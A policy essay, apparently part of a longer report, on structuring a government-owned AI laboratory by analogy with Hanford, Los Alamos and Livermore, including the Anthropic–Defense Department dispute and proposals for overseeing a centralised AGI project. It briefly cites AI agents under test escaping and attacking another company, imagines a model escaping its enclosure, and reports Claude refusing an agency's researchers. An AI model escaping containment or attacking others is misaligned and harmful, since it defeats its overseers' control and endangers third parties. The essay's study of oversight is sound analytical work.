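In May 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, asked DuPont to help with new plutonium reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina. DuPont agreed on condition that it have full responsibility for design, construction and at least initial operation, and that President Truman confirm by letter that national security required the project. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the company again took a one-dollar fee and gave up all patents and discoveries. It ran the plant until April 1989. By May 1950 General Electric had been operating Hanford for almost four years, so the AEC's return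 to DuPont suggests that owning the reactors, manuals and patents had not given the government DuPont's ability to design new reactors.

### Who paid for the damage

When DuPont left Hanford, it faced lawsuits over personal injuries, workers' compensation and pay. General Electric agreed with the state to handle compensation claims from DuPont's period as well as its own. Harm to people outside the site and to the land took much longer to become known.

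The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave nuclear indemnity a permanent legal basis. It combined private insurance with government cover for commercial power stations, authorised the AEC to indemnify its own contractors, and capped total liability for any one accident. In 1988 Congress made the indemnity compulsory in DOE's nuclear contracts and, in exchange, gave the department power to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. Knowing and wilful violations could be prosecuted as crimes. An operator today therefore has more to lose than DuPont did, although the government still bears the cost of a large accident.

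From the early 1990s, thousands of people who had lived downwind of Hanford sued DuPont, General Electric and other operators, arguing that radioactive iodine from the plant had caused thyroid disease. In 2005 a jury awarded two of them a little over $500,000 in total. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the companies could not escape liability by showing that they had worked to government specifications. The remaining cases were settled by 2015. Because of the indemnity, the government paid for the companies' defence and the damages.

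The government also kept the waste. The *1943 Memorandum* estimated that the plant would need storage for 25 million gallons of radioactive waste for each year at full capacity. It also records a decision not to recover the uranium in that waste, because developing a method would have taken effort away from making plutonium. Hanford now has 177 underground tanks holding more than 50 million gallons, and dozens of them have leaked or probably leaked. Most of this waste came from later operators and the Cold War expansion. DOE pays for the cleanup and estimates the remaining cost at several hundred billion dollars. It was reasonable for the government to pay, since it set the priorities and owned the site, but the people in the Army and at DuPont who made decisions in the 1940s never had to budget for the cleanup.

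### The same division for a frontier AI laboratory

A contract on the Hanford pattern would divide an AI laboratory's assets roughly as follows.

| Asset | At Hanford | At an AI laboratory | Can a contract transfer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Government owned the plant and arranged the electricity | Government owns the site and holds the power contracts | Yes |
| Chips | Government owned the reactors and equipment | Government buys the chips and replaces them every few years | Yes |
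| Model weights | Government owned the plutonium | Government owns weights that the operator trains for it | Ownership yes, but copies may remain |
| Training methods | Government held the patents, and the manuals stayed | Government owns the code, records and written procedures | Partly |
| Data | Government supplied the uranium | Government supplies its own data, and the operator licenses the rest | Partly, because others own much of it |
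| Staff | Nearly all moved to the next operator | The next operator offers everyone a job | No, since each person decides |
| Liability for harm | Government protected DuPont from loss | Government covers work it orders, and the operator covers its own products | The cost, yes |

Buildings, power and chips are the easy part of public ownership because the government could change operators without moving them, as it did at Hanford in 1946. But unlike reactors, chips are overtaken by newer designs within a few years. A government that bought a cluster once and never upgraded it would soon own a plant that no leading researcher wanted to use. Public ownership would work only with a steady budget for replacements.

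An operator could hand over a copy of the weights and keep the original, which DuPont could not do with plutonium. The contract would therefore need to require the operator to delete its copies and give inspectors access to its systems. It would also need to define delivery, since the DuPont contract made the government fully responsible for the plutonium once it was delivered. Ownership becomes harder to settle if the operator starts from one of its commercial models and trains it further on government data. The company would presumably keep ownership of the commercial model and license it to the government, which could use the resulting model but perhaps not freely modify it or pass it to a new operator.

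A contract can deliver only part of a company's training methods. A patent clause like DuPont's would transfer little, because AI companies mostly protect their methods by keeping them secret. The government would need rights to the code, the training logs and the records of failed experiments. Even these would leave out much practical judgement, such as when to stop a training run that is going wrong or which mixture of data to try next. Before accepting delivery, the government could test how complete the documents are by having a separate team train a small model from them.

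Staff keep the knowledge that the documents leave out. At Hanford, most workers lived in a government-built town beside a plant with no local competitor, and they had to join General Electric to keep their jobs. AI researchers could work for many other employers, and California, where several leading companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The government could require a departing operator to release its staff from any obligation to stay with the company, and it could pay bonuses to those who remained at the laboratory. But it could not make the senior researchers stay, and they are probably the closest equivalent to the DuPont engineers whom the AEC had to ask for again in 1950.

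The contract would need to sort training data by origin. The government could supply classified or administrative records and keep ownership of them. But the operator's other training data may include licensed text, material whose copyright is in dispute, and conversations with customers who never agreed to government use. A contractor cannot give the government rights it does not have, so the contract would have to list which data a successor could lawfully reuse. DuPont did not have this problem with uranium, because the government bought and delivered it.

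Groves's case for indemnity applies only partly to AI. AI risks are also hard to estimate, and secrecy could keep insurers from learning enough to set a price. But DuPont took on the danger reluctantly, for no profit, at the government's insistence, whereas a company that already sells similar models has chosen much of the risk itself. The government could reasonably cover harm from work it ordered, up to a stated limit, while the operator remained liable for its commercial products and for breaking agreed safety rules. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, already allows the Defense Department and some other agencies to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks, though an AI laboratory might need its own statute to cover members of the public as broadly as Price-Anderson does.

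The hardest cases would be accidents that did not fit clearly into one category. Suppose agents under test at a government-owned laboratory escaped and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The government would have ordered the test, the operator's staff would have built the enclosure, and the agents and the methods behind them might have come from the operator's commercial work. Under DuPont's terms, the government would pay all the costs. Under a narrower clause, the parties would have to establish whose decision caused the harm, so the contract would need to require detailed logs of each test and specify who kept them.

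## Controlling the mission through a sponsor and a contract

A sponsor, like the Army at Hanford, does not employ the people who run its laboratory. It cannot promote or dismiss them or give them daily instructions, so it steers them through money, contract terms and inspection.

### How a sponsor gives direction

DOE controls its laboratories' missions first through the budget. Congress appropriates money under separate headings, such as weapons or basic science, and DOE's programme offices pass it to the laboratories with written authorisations for particular work. A director who wants to enter a new field has to persuade one of these offices to pay, or draw on the laboratory's small self-directed fund. The management and operating contract contains a *statement of work*, which lists the laboratory's missions in broad terms. Each year DOE adds a performance plan with specific goals and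 rates the operator against it. The operator usually needs DOE's consent to replace the laboratory's director.

DOE orders are the department's rules on subjects such as radiation protection and cybersecurity. An order generally binds the operator only if the contract includes it. Each DOE centre also has a field office on site, where, as Gallo notes, federal employees supervise daily operations. Since 2002 DOE has been shifting from checking individual activities to reviewing each contractor's own system for catching problems. The National Academy of Public Administration urged caution in 2013, because some of these systems were more mature than others and DOE had not verified that they could find problems before they occurred.

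DOD controls its FFRDCs more closely than DOE does. A DOD sponsor approves each task and can turn down a single study, whereas DOE more often funds a programme and then inspects how the laboratory carries it out. DOD also divides among its centres the staff time that Congress allows them each year, which in effect caps each centre's funding.

Defenders of the model say that the sponsor decides what the laboratory will do and the laboratory decides how. Gallo reports that some critics of DOE regard this rule as the original intent of the FFRDC and want to return to it. The rule works well when both sides agree on the goal, but it gives little guidance when the laboratory's experts think the goal is wrong, or when the method determines what the sponsor can do with the product.

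### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Within weeks American officials were arguing about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which sponsored Los Alamos, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee.

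All eight members at the October meeting advised against a crash programme. They thought that an intense effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but that it would use reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, said the United States should never produce the weapon, because it might become an instrument of genocide. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The five commissioners then voted three to two against the programme. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the wartime project, voted with the majority.

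Scientists were on both sides of the dispute. Edward Teller of Los Alamos wanted the bomb, as did Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez of the University of California, who lobbied members of Congress. The military chiefs also supported it. President Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the commission's chairman to advise him, met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, and ordered the work to go ahead. He had clear authority to do so, and the advisers could only try to persuade him, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the commission to produce bombs only with the President's express direction, renewed at least once a year.

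Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to make. Calculations in 1950 showed that the favoured design would probably fail, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one only in early 1951. Los Alamos tested a device based on it in November 1952. The President's goal therefore depended on the laboratory's freedom to choose its methods.

Individual scientists could still refuse to take part. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, declined to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but changed his mind after the Korean War began. But when the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, the charges against him included his resistance to the hydrogen bomb.

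### A rival laboratory at Livermore

A sponsor can also control a laboratory by creating a competitor. Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly, left in late 1951 and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. The General Advisory Committee repeatedly advised against it, partly because it would divide a small pool of experts. The Air Force supported Teller and began exploring a laboratory of its own, which would have threatened the commission's control of weapons design. The commission gave way, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. The University of California managed both laboratories.

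Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen bomb two months after Livermore opened. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, largely failed, and the first left part of its test tower standing. By 1960, though, Livermore had designed the warhead for Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines. It also gave the government a second group of cleared experts who could criticise the first group's designs, which few officials could do themselves. But the government now had a second large institution with staff to keep busy and its own reasons to lobby for new warheads.

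The founding of Livermore also suggests that a sponsor does not always set the mission alone. One scientist and a military service that wanted the product pushed the commission into a decision it had resisted.

### The directors' yearly letters

The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since September 1992, so the government relies heavily on the laboratories to judge whether its weapons still work. President Clinton asked for a yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress later made it a legal requirement. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons their laboratory is responsible for, and state whether any problem requires an underground test. The law also requires them to use "red teams" of experts who challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The commander of the US forces responsible for nuclear weapons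 makes a separate assessment.

The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may add comments, but they must send the directors' reports to the President without change, and the President must send them on to Congress. A separate statute forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, to constrain a director from giving professional views on the stockpile to the President or Congress. The President still decides whether to test.

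The safeguard is limited because directors work for operators whose contracts depend on the department, and because much of the detail is secret. No director is publicly known to have called for a test through this process. This could be because the weapons are sound or because directors hesitate to give unwelcome news, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

### Micromanagement and mission creep

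DOE's control became steadily more detailed, and reviewers kept objecting. In 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, found that oversight by DOE and Congress had taken away much of the independence that contractor operation was meant to provide. It proposed transferring the laboratories to a nonprofit corporation with its own board, but Congress did not do so. Congress later created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within DOE, partly to give nuclear weapons work clearer management. In 2014 a congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and Admiral Richard Mies concluded that this reform had failed and that relations between the NNSA and its contractors were badly damaged.

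In 2015, a commission on all of DOE's laboratories reached a similar conclusion. Gallo reports that it recommended giving the laboratories more authority and then holding each one to a high standard of transparency and accountability. The think tanks that criticised DOE's second-guessing in a 2013 report had partly explained it by the department's tendency to add rules for every laboratory when one made a mistake. They thought it should discipline the operator responsible instead. Officials also have a personal reason to add checks, since they are more likely to take the blame for an accident than for a delayed experiment.

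But the GAO has listed DOE's contract management as at high risk of waste, fraud and mismanagement since the early 1990s. It narrowed the listing in 2009 to major contracts and projects in the NNSA and the department's cleanup office, and still wanted improvement there in 2025. These findings are compatible with the complaints about micromanagement. DOE may check too many purchases and procedures while knowing too little about whether a large project will finish on time, a problem that more approvals would not correct.

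The opposite complaint is *mission creep*, in which a laboratory spreads into new fields or takes on too many outside customers. One answer is DOD's staff-year limit, which makes the department choose its most important tasks. But the limit does not cover work that the centres do for other agencies, and the Defense Business Board found it unclear how rigorously the department allocates the staff years. DOD officials told the GAO in 2018 that the limit also pushed work into later years. A cap on the amount of work controls its subject only crudely, and a specific statement of work would probably do more to prevent mission creep.

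### Who would approve what at an AI laboratory

The most important decisions at a public AI laboratory would be whether to start a training run, release a model, use it for military purposes or halt the work.

Training runs have the closest nuclear counterpart, in weapons tests. Presidents approved series of tests in advance, and the laboratories designed the devices. An AI sponsor could similarly approve the purpose and budget of each large training run and leave the methods to the operator. Approval at the start would not be enough, though, because a model can develop abilities that its makers did not expect. Nuclear designers were also surprised, as in 1954, when the Castle Bravo test was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

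Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that the project's leaders receive a report at regular intervals, such as every quarter; when "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, rises by a set amount; and when the AI shows any ability on an agreed list. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's required them after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. She would set the reporting thresholds well below the level of danger at which work must stop. This would give the sponsor time to decide without requiring a site office to approve every experiment.

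Releasing a model has no good nuclear counterpart, because the weapons laboratories deliver their designs to a single customer. An FFRDC may not compete with private firms, so its sponsor's decisions about release would mostly concern which agencies and outside researchers could use a model. If the operator also had a commercial business, the contract would have to specify whether it could use what it learned at the laboratory in its own products, and who would check that it complied.

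The President and the armed forces would normally decide on military use. Los Alamos, for example, designs warheads and has no say over targets. But AI developers train models to refuse some requests, so how a laboratory trains a model can limit what the military can do with it. A sponsor that left training methods entirely to the operator might discover those limits during an operation. The parties would need to agree on a written list of refusals before training began.

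The sponsor could halt the work by withdrawing money or issuing a stop-work order. DOE's safety rules also allow a contractor's employee to stop work that exposes people to imminent danger. An AI contract could extend this right to an engineer who saw a model escaping its enclosure, provided it also protected people who raised a false alarm in good faith.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

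Anthropic's dispute with DOD, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested what happens when a supplier refuses part of the military's mission. Anthropic was an ordinary commercial supplier, so the case is only a partial guide to a government laboratory. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account from a court petition. Anthropic says the department began using its model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then in September insisted on access for "all lawful uses". The company says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

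On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept the department's terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The department could have ended the contract, worth up to $200 million, and bought from a competitor. Instead, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries.

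The department relied on two statutes, and the courts have reached different results on them. In August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the first, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

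The second statute covers manipulation of a system by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies this broader definition as the main difference between the cases. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The majority found it reasonable to fear that the model might fail during a mission. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that they did not matter, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The ruling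 lets DOD keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it does not bar them from the rest of the government.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small basis for a prediction.

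The department's best argument is the practical one in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), that commanders cannot be sure a vital system will work if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The worry is legitimate, especially if the limits are trained into the model. It justifies choosing another supplier, and perhaps removing the product from combat systems, but it does not explain a ban on companies' unrelated business with Anthropic.

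Anthropic's limits alone do not seem to explain the breakdown. OpenAI says that its contracts with the department also exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' contracts may differ in wording or in who has the final say, but the public descriptions are too brief to tell. Officials also describe Anthropic's limits more broadly than the company does. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

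A government laboratory would shift power from the operator to the government. If the government owned the weights, it could hire another operator to remove the model's refusals, although the original researchers might not help. It would also be harder for the operator to refuse the government's requests. Anthropic had many other customers and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, whereas Los Alamos and Sandia get almost all of their research money from the federal government. An operator that depended on one sponsor would need the right to decline specified uses, or to leave after a notice period, without losing its other federal business.

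### Choosing the sponsor

The sponsor's existing duties would influence what it asked the laboratory to do.

| Candidate | What it would bring | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DOE | 16 FFRDCs, supercomputers and cleared staff | A long record of micromanagement and weak control of large projects |
| DOD | Approval of each task, and a ready user for the results | It would judge models that it wanted to use, and Congress bars it from creating new FFRDCs |
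| Commerce | AI testers at CAISI, an existing FFRDC at NIST and no weapons of its own | Little experience of running large secret sites |
| Super Intelligence Force | Direct access to the President and members from several agencies | It coordinates other agencies and does not run laboratories |

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group answers to the President and his chief of staff, and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes it will not function as a research laboratory. The group could help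 choose a sponsor, but an FFRDC also needs stable funding, contracting staff and experts who can judge the work, and nothing announced so far suggests that the group has them.

DOE looks like the best sponsor for a laboratory that trains models or holds their weights, because it already manages classified sites run by contractors. Commerce is a better choice for one that only tests models, since it has no weapons programme to favour. DOD could pay either laboratory for particular work without controlling its whole mission. Making DOD the sponsor would be a problem in the present administration, because Michael, whose office is responsible for the department's FFRDC programme, is a leading public critic of Anthropic. Other AI companies would have reason to wonder what would happen if they refused a task.

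Agencies could also share sponsorship, as the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration do for one centre. This would prevent any one department from setting the mission alone, but it would add to the divided authority that DOE's critics complain about. One agency would therefore need the final say on safety.

### One executive with both the mission and the model

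A centralised project would give one President control over the choice of goals, the model and its military use. Truman had similar authority over the hydrogen bomb, but the law then required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed. Private competition is another check today, because several companies can build strong models and each can refuse a government request. A government monopoly would remove that check, whereas a public laboratory working alongside private companies would preserve most of it, which is a good reason to prefer the public laboratory.

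Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. If it does, she proposes that Congress empower a board of technical experts to approve or block new training runs and any expansion of what the AI systems are allowed to do. Leaders and technical staff could both trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to show at set checkpoints that continuing was safe. Staff could raise disagreements through a formal process that had to produce a decision, and a representative would keep them anonymous. An internal audit team would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

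The binding board is the most important of these proposals, because Truman could lawfully ignore purely advisory bodies. It is also the most vulnerable, since a President who could dismiss its members at will might replace them. Congress could require public notice of any dismissal and a waiting period before a blocked run went ahead. Courts might reject stronger protections for members. The board would also need its own technical staff so that it did not depend on the laboratory for the facts.

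Congress's access to information from contractors is also at risk. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors to tell the White House at once when Congress asks about their government work. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that they must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, or risk losing contracts. The order would presumably cover a laboratory's operator. Lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* point out that it does not override Congress's power to issue subpoenas, so an operator could face penalties from either Congress or the executive branch.

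Federal law still forbids contractors to punish employees for telling members of Congress about serious dangers or abuses, but National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that these statutes do not apply to the intelligence agencies. Staff at an AI laboratory working for one of those agencies could therefore have weaker protection, which is a reason to choose a different sponsor.

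Congress could also copy the law on the weapons directors' letters. An AI laboratory's director would report before each major training run, and at least once a year, on what the models could do and whether the staff could still control them. The sponsor could attach its comments but could not edit the report, and Congress would receive it on a fixed date. A later President could not end the reports by executive order, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

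## Choosing a university as operator: Los Alamos and Livermore

The Army chose DuPont for Hanford because it needed a company that could build and run a factory. At Los Alamos it needed physicists, and in early 1943 it asked the University of California to employ them. The university ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, and Livermore from its opening in 1952 until 2007. For much of that time, its professors argued about whether the university was really in charge of the laboratories and whether it should be involved at all.

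### Why the Army asked a university

General Groves wanted a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform, and Robert Oppenheimer, his choice as director, agreed at first. But according to *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, the scientists Oppenheimer needed were reluctant to become soldiers. Most of them already did war research for universities under contracts with a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists at MIT's radar laboratory, doubted that a military environment suited scientific research.

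Groves and James Conant, a senior science adviser to the government, offered a compromise in a letter of 25 February (Groves and Conant, 1943: *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*). The laboratory would start on "a strictly civilian basis" under a contract with the University of California. Commissioned officers would take over the scientific work when it became more dangerous, though not before January 1944, and no civilian would have to accept a commission. Bacher came, but handed in a resignation that would take effect on the day of the military takeover, which never happened. Rabi stayed at MIT and consulted for Los Alamos, the Nuclear Museum reports.

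The University of California was a familiar employer to scientists, and it had run secret work before, including a naval sound laboratory in San Diego with about 600 employees. Still, Seidel (1992) suggests in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* that the contract was an afterthought, since the Army had already chosen the site, the equipment and the men. Robert Underhill, who negotiated for the Regents, the university's governing board, was told to expect no more than 250 people and $7.5 million a year. The Army did not tell him or the Regents what the laboratory was for. Pelfrey (2018) relates in *History's Coils* that the university's president, Robert Sproul, once guessed in public that the laboratory was working on "a death ray".

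### How little the university controlled

Groves chose Oppenheimer as director despite the doubts of other scientists on the project, including Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had brought much of the university into war research and who was appalled by the choice. A committee in Washington set the laboratory's goals, and the Army officer who commanded the site reported directly to Groves. The university handled business management and purchasing, but had no representative at Los Alamos with authority comparable to Oppenheimer's or the commander's. After the war Groves also chose Oppenheimer's successor without consulting the university.

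Sproul and the Regents wanted to leave Los Alamos. In 1946 Sproul said he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico", though he also wanted to keep Lawrence close to atomic research. By the autumn of 1947 Lawrence was asking the new Atomic Energy Commission for $9.6 million to build a particle accelerator called the Bevatron, and a laboratory at Brookhaven, New York, was competing for the money. Underhill told Sproul that the Regents might cooperate over Los Alamos if doing so helped Lawrence get the accelerator. He wanted everyone to understand that the university was "simply lending a name and holding things together". The university continued to operate Los Alamos, and Lawrence got the Bevatron.

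Seidel, who wrote his history at Los Alamos, concludes that the university operated both laboratories only nominally. It supplied purchasing and personnel services but did not meaningfully direct the work. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) describes much the same arrangement four decades after the war. The Regents selected the laboratory directors, with the Energy Secretary's agreement, and the directors settled programmes and budgets with DOE. DOE also had to approve the salaries of some 3,500 staff. David Gardner, then the university's president, told the committee that he would refuse any arrangement that put the university "into the loop regarding budget and program".

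### What the laboratories gained

The laboratories' combined staff, all university employees, grew from about 7,400 in 1960 to 16,000 in 1988. Pelfrey explains that DOE could not dismiss them, and that for about three decades DOE and the university worked on a principle they called "mutuality". The university had broad freedom over how to meet DOE's priorities, and the two settled differences by discussion.

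A faculty subcommittee listed the practical benefits of university operation in the University of California Academic Senate's *Interim Report to the University of California Committee on Research Policy* (2003). Staff belonged to a successful university pension plan, children of Los Alamos employees paid the university's in-state tuition, and the university's prestige helped with recruitment. The pension and tuition benefits are documented, but their effect on the quality of the staff is much less certain, because the main evidence is what staff and managers said.

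The 1989 committee interviewed every staff member who asked for a meeting. All of them favoured the university, praising the campus-like atmosphere and the personnel benefits. However, these volunteers were not a random sample, and they had a personal interest in protecting their pensions. Outside experts told the committee that no organisation could run the laboratories better, but several thought some alternatives would do equally well. *The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a fact sheet from the laboratory, which is an interested party, credits the university with creating the environment that good weapons stewardship requires.

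In fiscal 1995 Los Alamos scientists published with 333 University of California faculty members and 1,215 from other universities, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy* (1996). Livermore reported "interactions" with 223 of the university's faculty and 129 from elsewhere, but the committee could not establish what counted as an interaction. Livermore is close to the Berkeley and Davis campuses and Los Alamos is in another state, so distance probably affected these research ties more than the operating contract did.

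The committee also looked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which private companies had always run. Almost half the University of Tennessee's faculty in departments such as physics and chemistry collaborated with the laboratory. The committee concluded that close ties to a campus depended on keeping classified work physically separate from other work. At Livermore and Los Alamos, classified work was closely mixed with open research, and visitors needed an escort in many buildings even when their own subject was not secret.

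The university placed almost no restrictions on publishing unclassified work. Its defenders also claimed that it allowed scientists to tell Washington things it did not want to hear. In 1999, after a spy scandal, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson gave the Los Alamos director, John Browne, a list of employees to fire, and repeated the demand in front of television cameras. Browne refused. The university appointed an independent panel and disciplined three people more severely than the panel had advised, but fired none of them.

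But the university did much less for employees who disagreed with their own laboratory. Roy Woodruff, a Livermore manager, lost his position after criticising Edward Teller's claims for a laser weapon. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist there, lost his security clearance over an article. The 1996 committee found that everything in the article had appeared in the Congressional Record, and it saw little evidence that the university had protected such critics. In The Scientist's *U of California Debates Its Role in Managing Federal Weapons Labs*, Walter Kohn, a physicist who served on the 1989 committee, said that nobody had ever documented more open discussion at the two laboratories than at those with other operators.

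### The dispute on campus

Opposition to the Vietnam War made the weapons contracts a campus issue. In 1969 the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, set up a committee under the political scientist Paul Zinner. The committee reported in 1970 that the university was a "benevolent absentee landlord" and that the Regents' role was "largely ornamental". All but one member thought running the laboratories was acceptable in principle, provided the university took real control. The dissenter, a geophysicist, called nuclear weapons "an unfit business" for a university.

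The Regents responded by appointing advisory committees, but the next contract, in 1972, differed little. By the late 1970s Governor Jerry Brown was expressing doubts about the contracts, and a Berkeley group was campaigning to convert the laboratories to civilian research. President David Saxon appointed a new committee under William Gerberding, a senior administrator at the Los Angeles campus. In 1978 the Gerberding committee recommended that the university stay, but a majority made this conditional on significant changes. The most important was a board of overseers, made up of Regents, faculty and others, that would review all the laboratories' programmes and policies.

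DOE opposed the board, and the university dropped the idea. In 1981 a DOE official wrote to Saxon that the operator of the weapons laboratories was required to carry out its contractual responsibilities, "not to subject them to the crucible of public debate". His letter is the clearest evidence for the critics' claim that the university lent its name without exercising control. It also shows that the university was not solely to blame, because DOE refused when the president's office showed some interest in supervising the programmes.

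Protests continued through the 1980s, including a 1982 demonstration at Livermore pictured in FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*. In 1989 a Senate committee under Malcolm Jendresen, a professor of dentistry, set five tests for a university's public service: it should support teaching and research, respect freedom of expression, be something the university could do as well as anyone else, do the university no serious harm, and contribute to human well-being. Seven of the eight members found that running the laboratories failed these tests, and six wanted the university to withdraw gradually.

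The committee also considered how much management time the laboratories took. More than twenty university offices dealt with them, and the senior vice president for academic affairs spent up to a fifth of his time on them. A former student regent recalled that the board's laboratory committee had met six times during his term, while the board had discussed undergraduate teaching only once, briefly. The university got little money in return. Its allowance for fiscal 1989 was $12.25 million. About $2.4 million of this covered administration, and the state of California took more than half of the rest.

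The faculty voted on the issue four times:

| Year | Faculty vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 57% against ending the contracts, and 74% for changing them | The 1972 contract stayed much the same |
| 1990 | 64.4% for phasing the contracts out | The Regents renewed them |
| 1996 | 61% for keeping them | The university kept them |
| 2004 | About three to one for keeping them | The university bid, with private partners |

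Every campus supported withdrawal in the 1990 ballot, in which 45% of the faculty voted. The chair of the Senate's council told the Regents that 28% were for it, 15% against and 57% "other", apparently counting faculty who had not voted as "other". The Los Angeles Times' *Renew Nuclear Labs Role, UC Urged* (1990) reported that the Regents' laboratory committee unanimously backed renewal that September. The full board approved the new contracts.

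By 1996 opinion had reversed. The Senate's research committee again proposed withdrawal, but the faculty voted to keep the contracts. The University of California Academic Senate's *DOE Labs Issue Comes Front and Center* (1996) records that several Senate leaders criticised the committee's report. The end of the Cold War and of nuclear testing probably made the contracts easier to accept. In 2004 supporters cited joint research, and nearly two-thirds of respondents regarded the university's role as a historic public service.

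The university's presidents had argued that elected officials should decide whether the country needed nuclear weapons, and that if it did, the university could at least give the scientists independence. Defenders also warned that the alternative was a weapons contractor. This was plausible, because companies already ran similar laboratories: AT&T ran Sandia, and Martin Marietta, which made missiles, ran Oak Ridge. But in 1979 a DOE advisory board recommended keeping the university and, if that failed, considering an independent nonprofit corporation first. Two of the people who studied the question for the board were unlikely to underrate the university, because one worked at Livermore and the other, Harold Agnew, had recently directed Los Alamos, as Physics Today reported in part.

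The 2003 faculty subcommittee, which assumed the contracts would continue, accepted much of the critics' case. It wrote that the university "sponsors the laboratories and lends its good name to their operation". When something went wrong, the public blamed the university for events it had little say in.

### What changed for staff in 2006 and 2007

After a series of security and management scandals, Congress required DOE to open both contracts to competition. The university won, but as one partner in each of two new limited liability companies. At Los Alamos its partners were the engineering firm Bechtel, the nuclear contractor Babcock & Wilcox and Washington Group International. The Livermore company had the same partners plus Battelle, a nonprofit that runs several laboratories. Only about a quarter of the faculty had supported an industrial partner in the 2004 poll.

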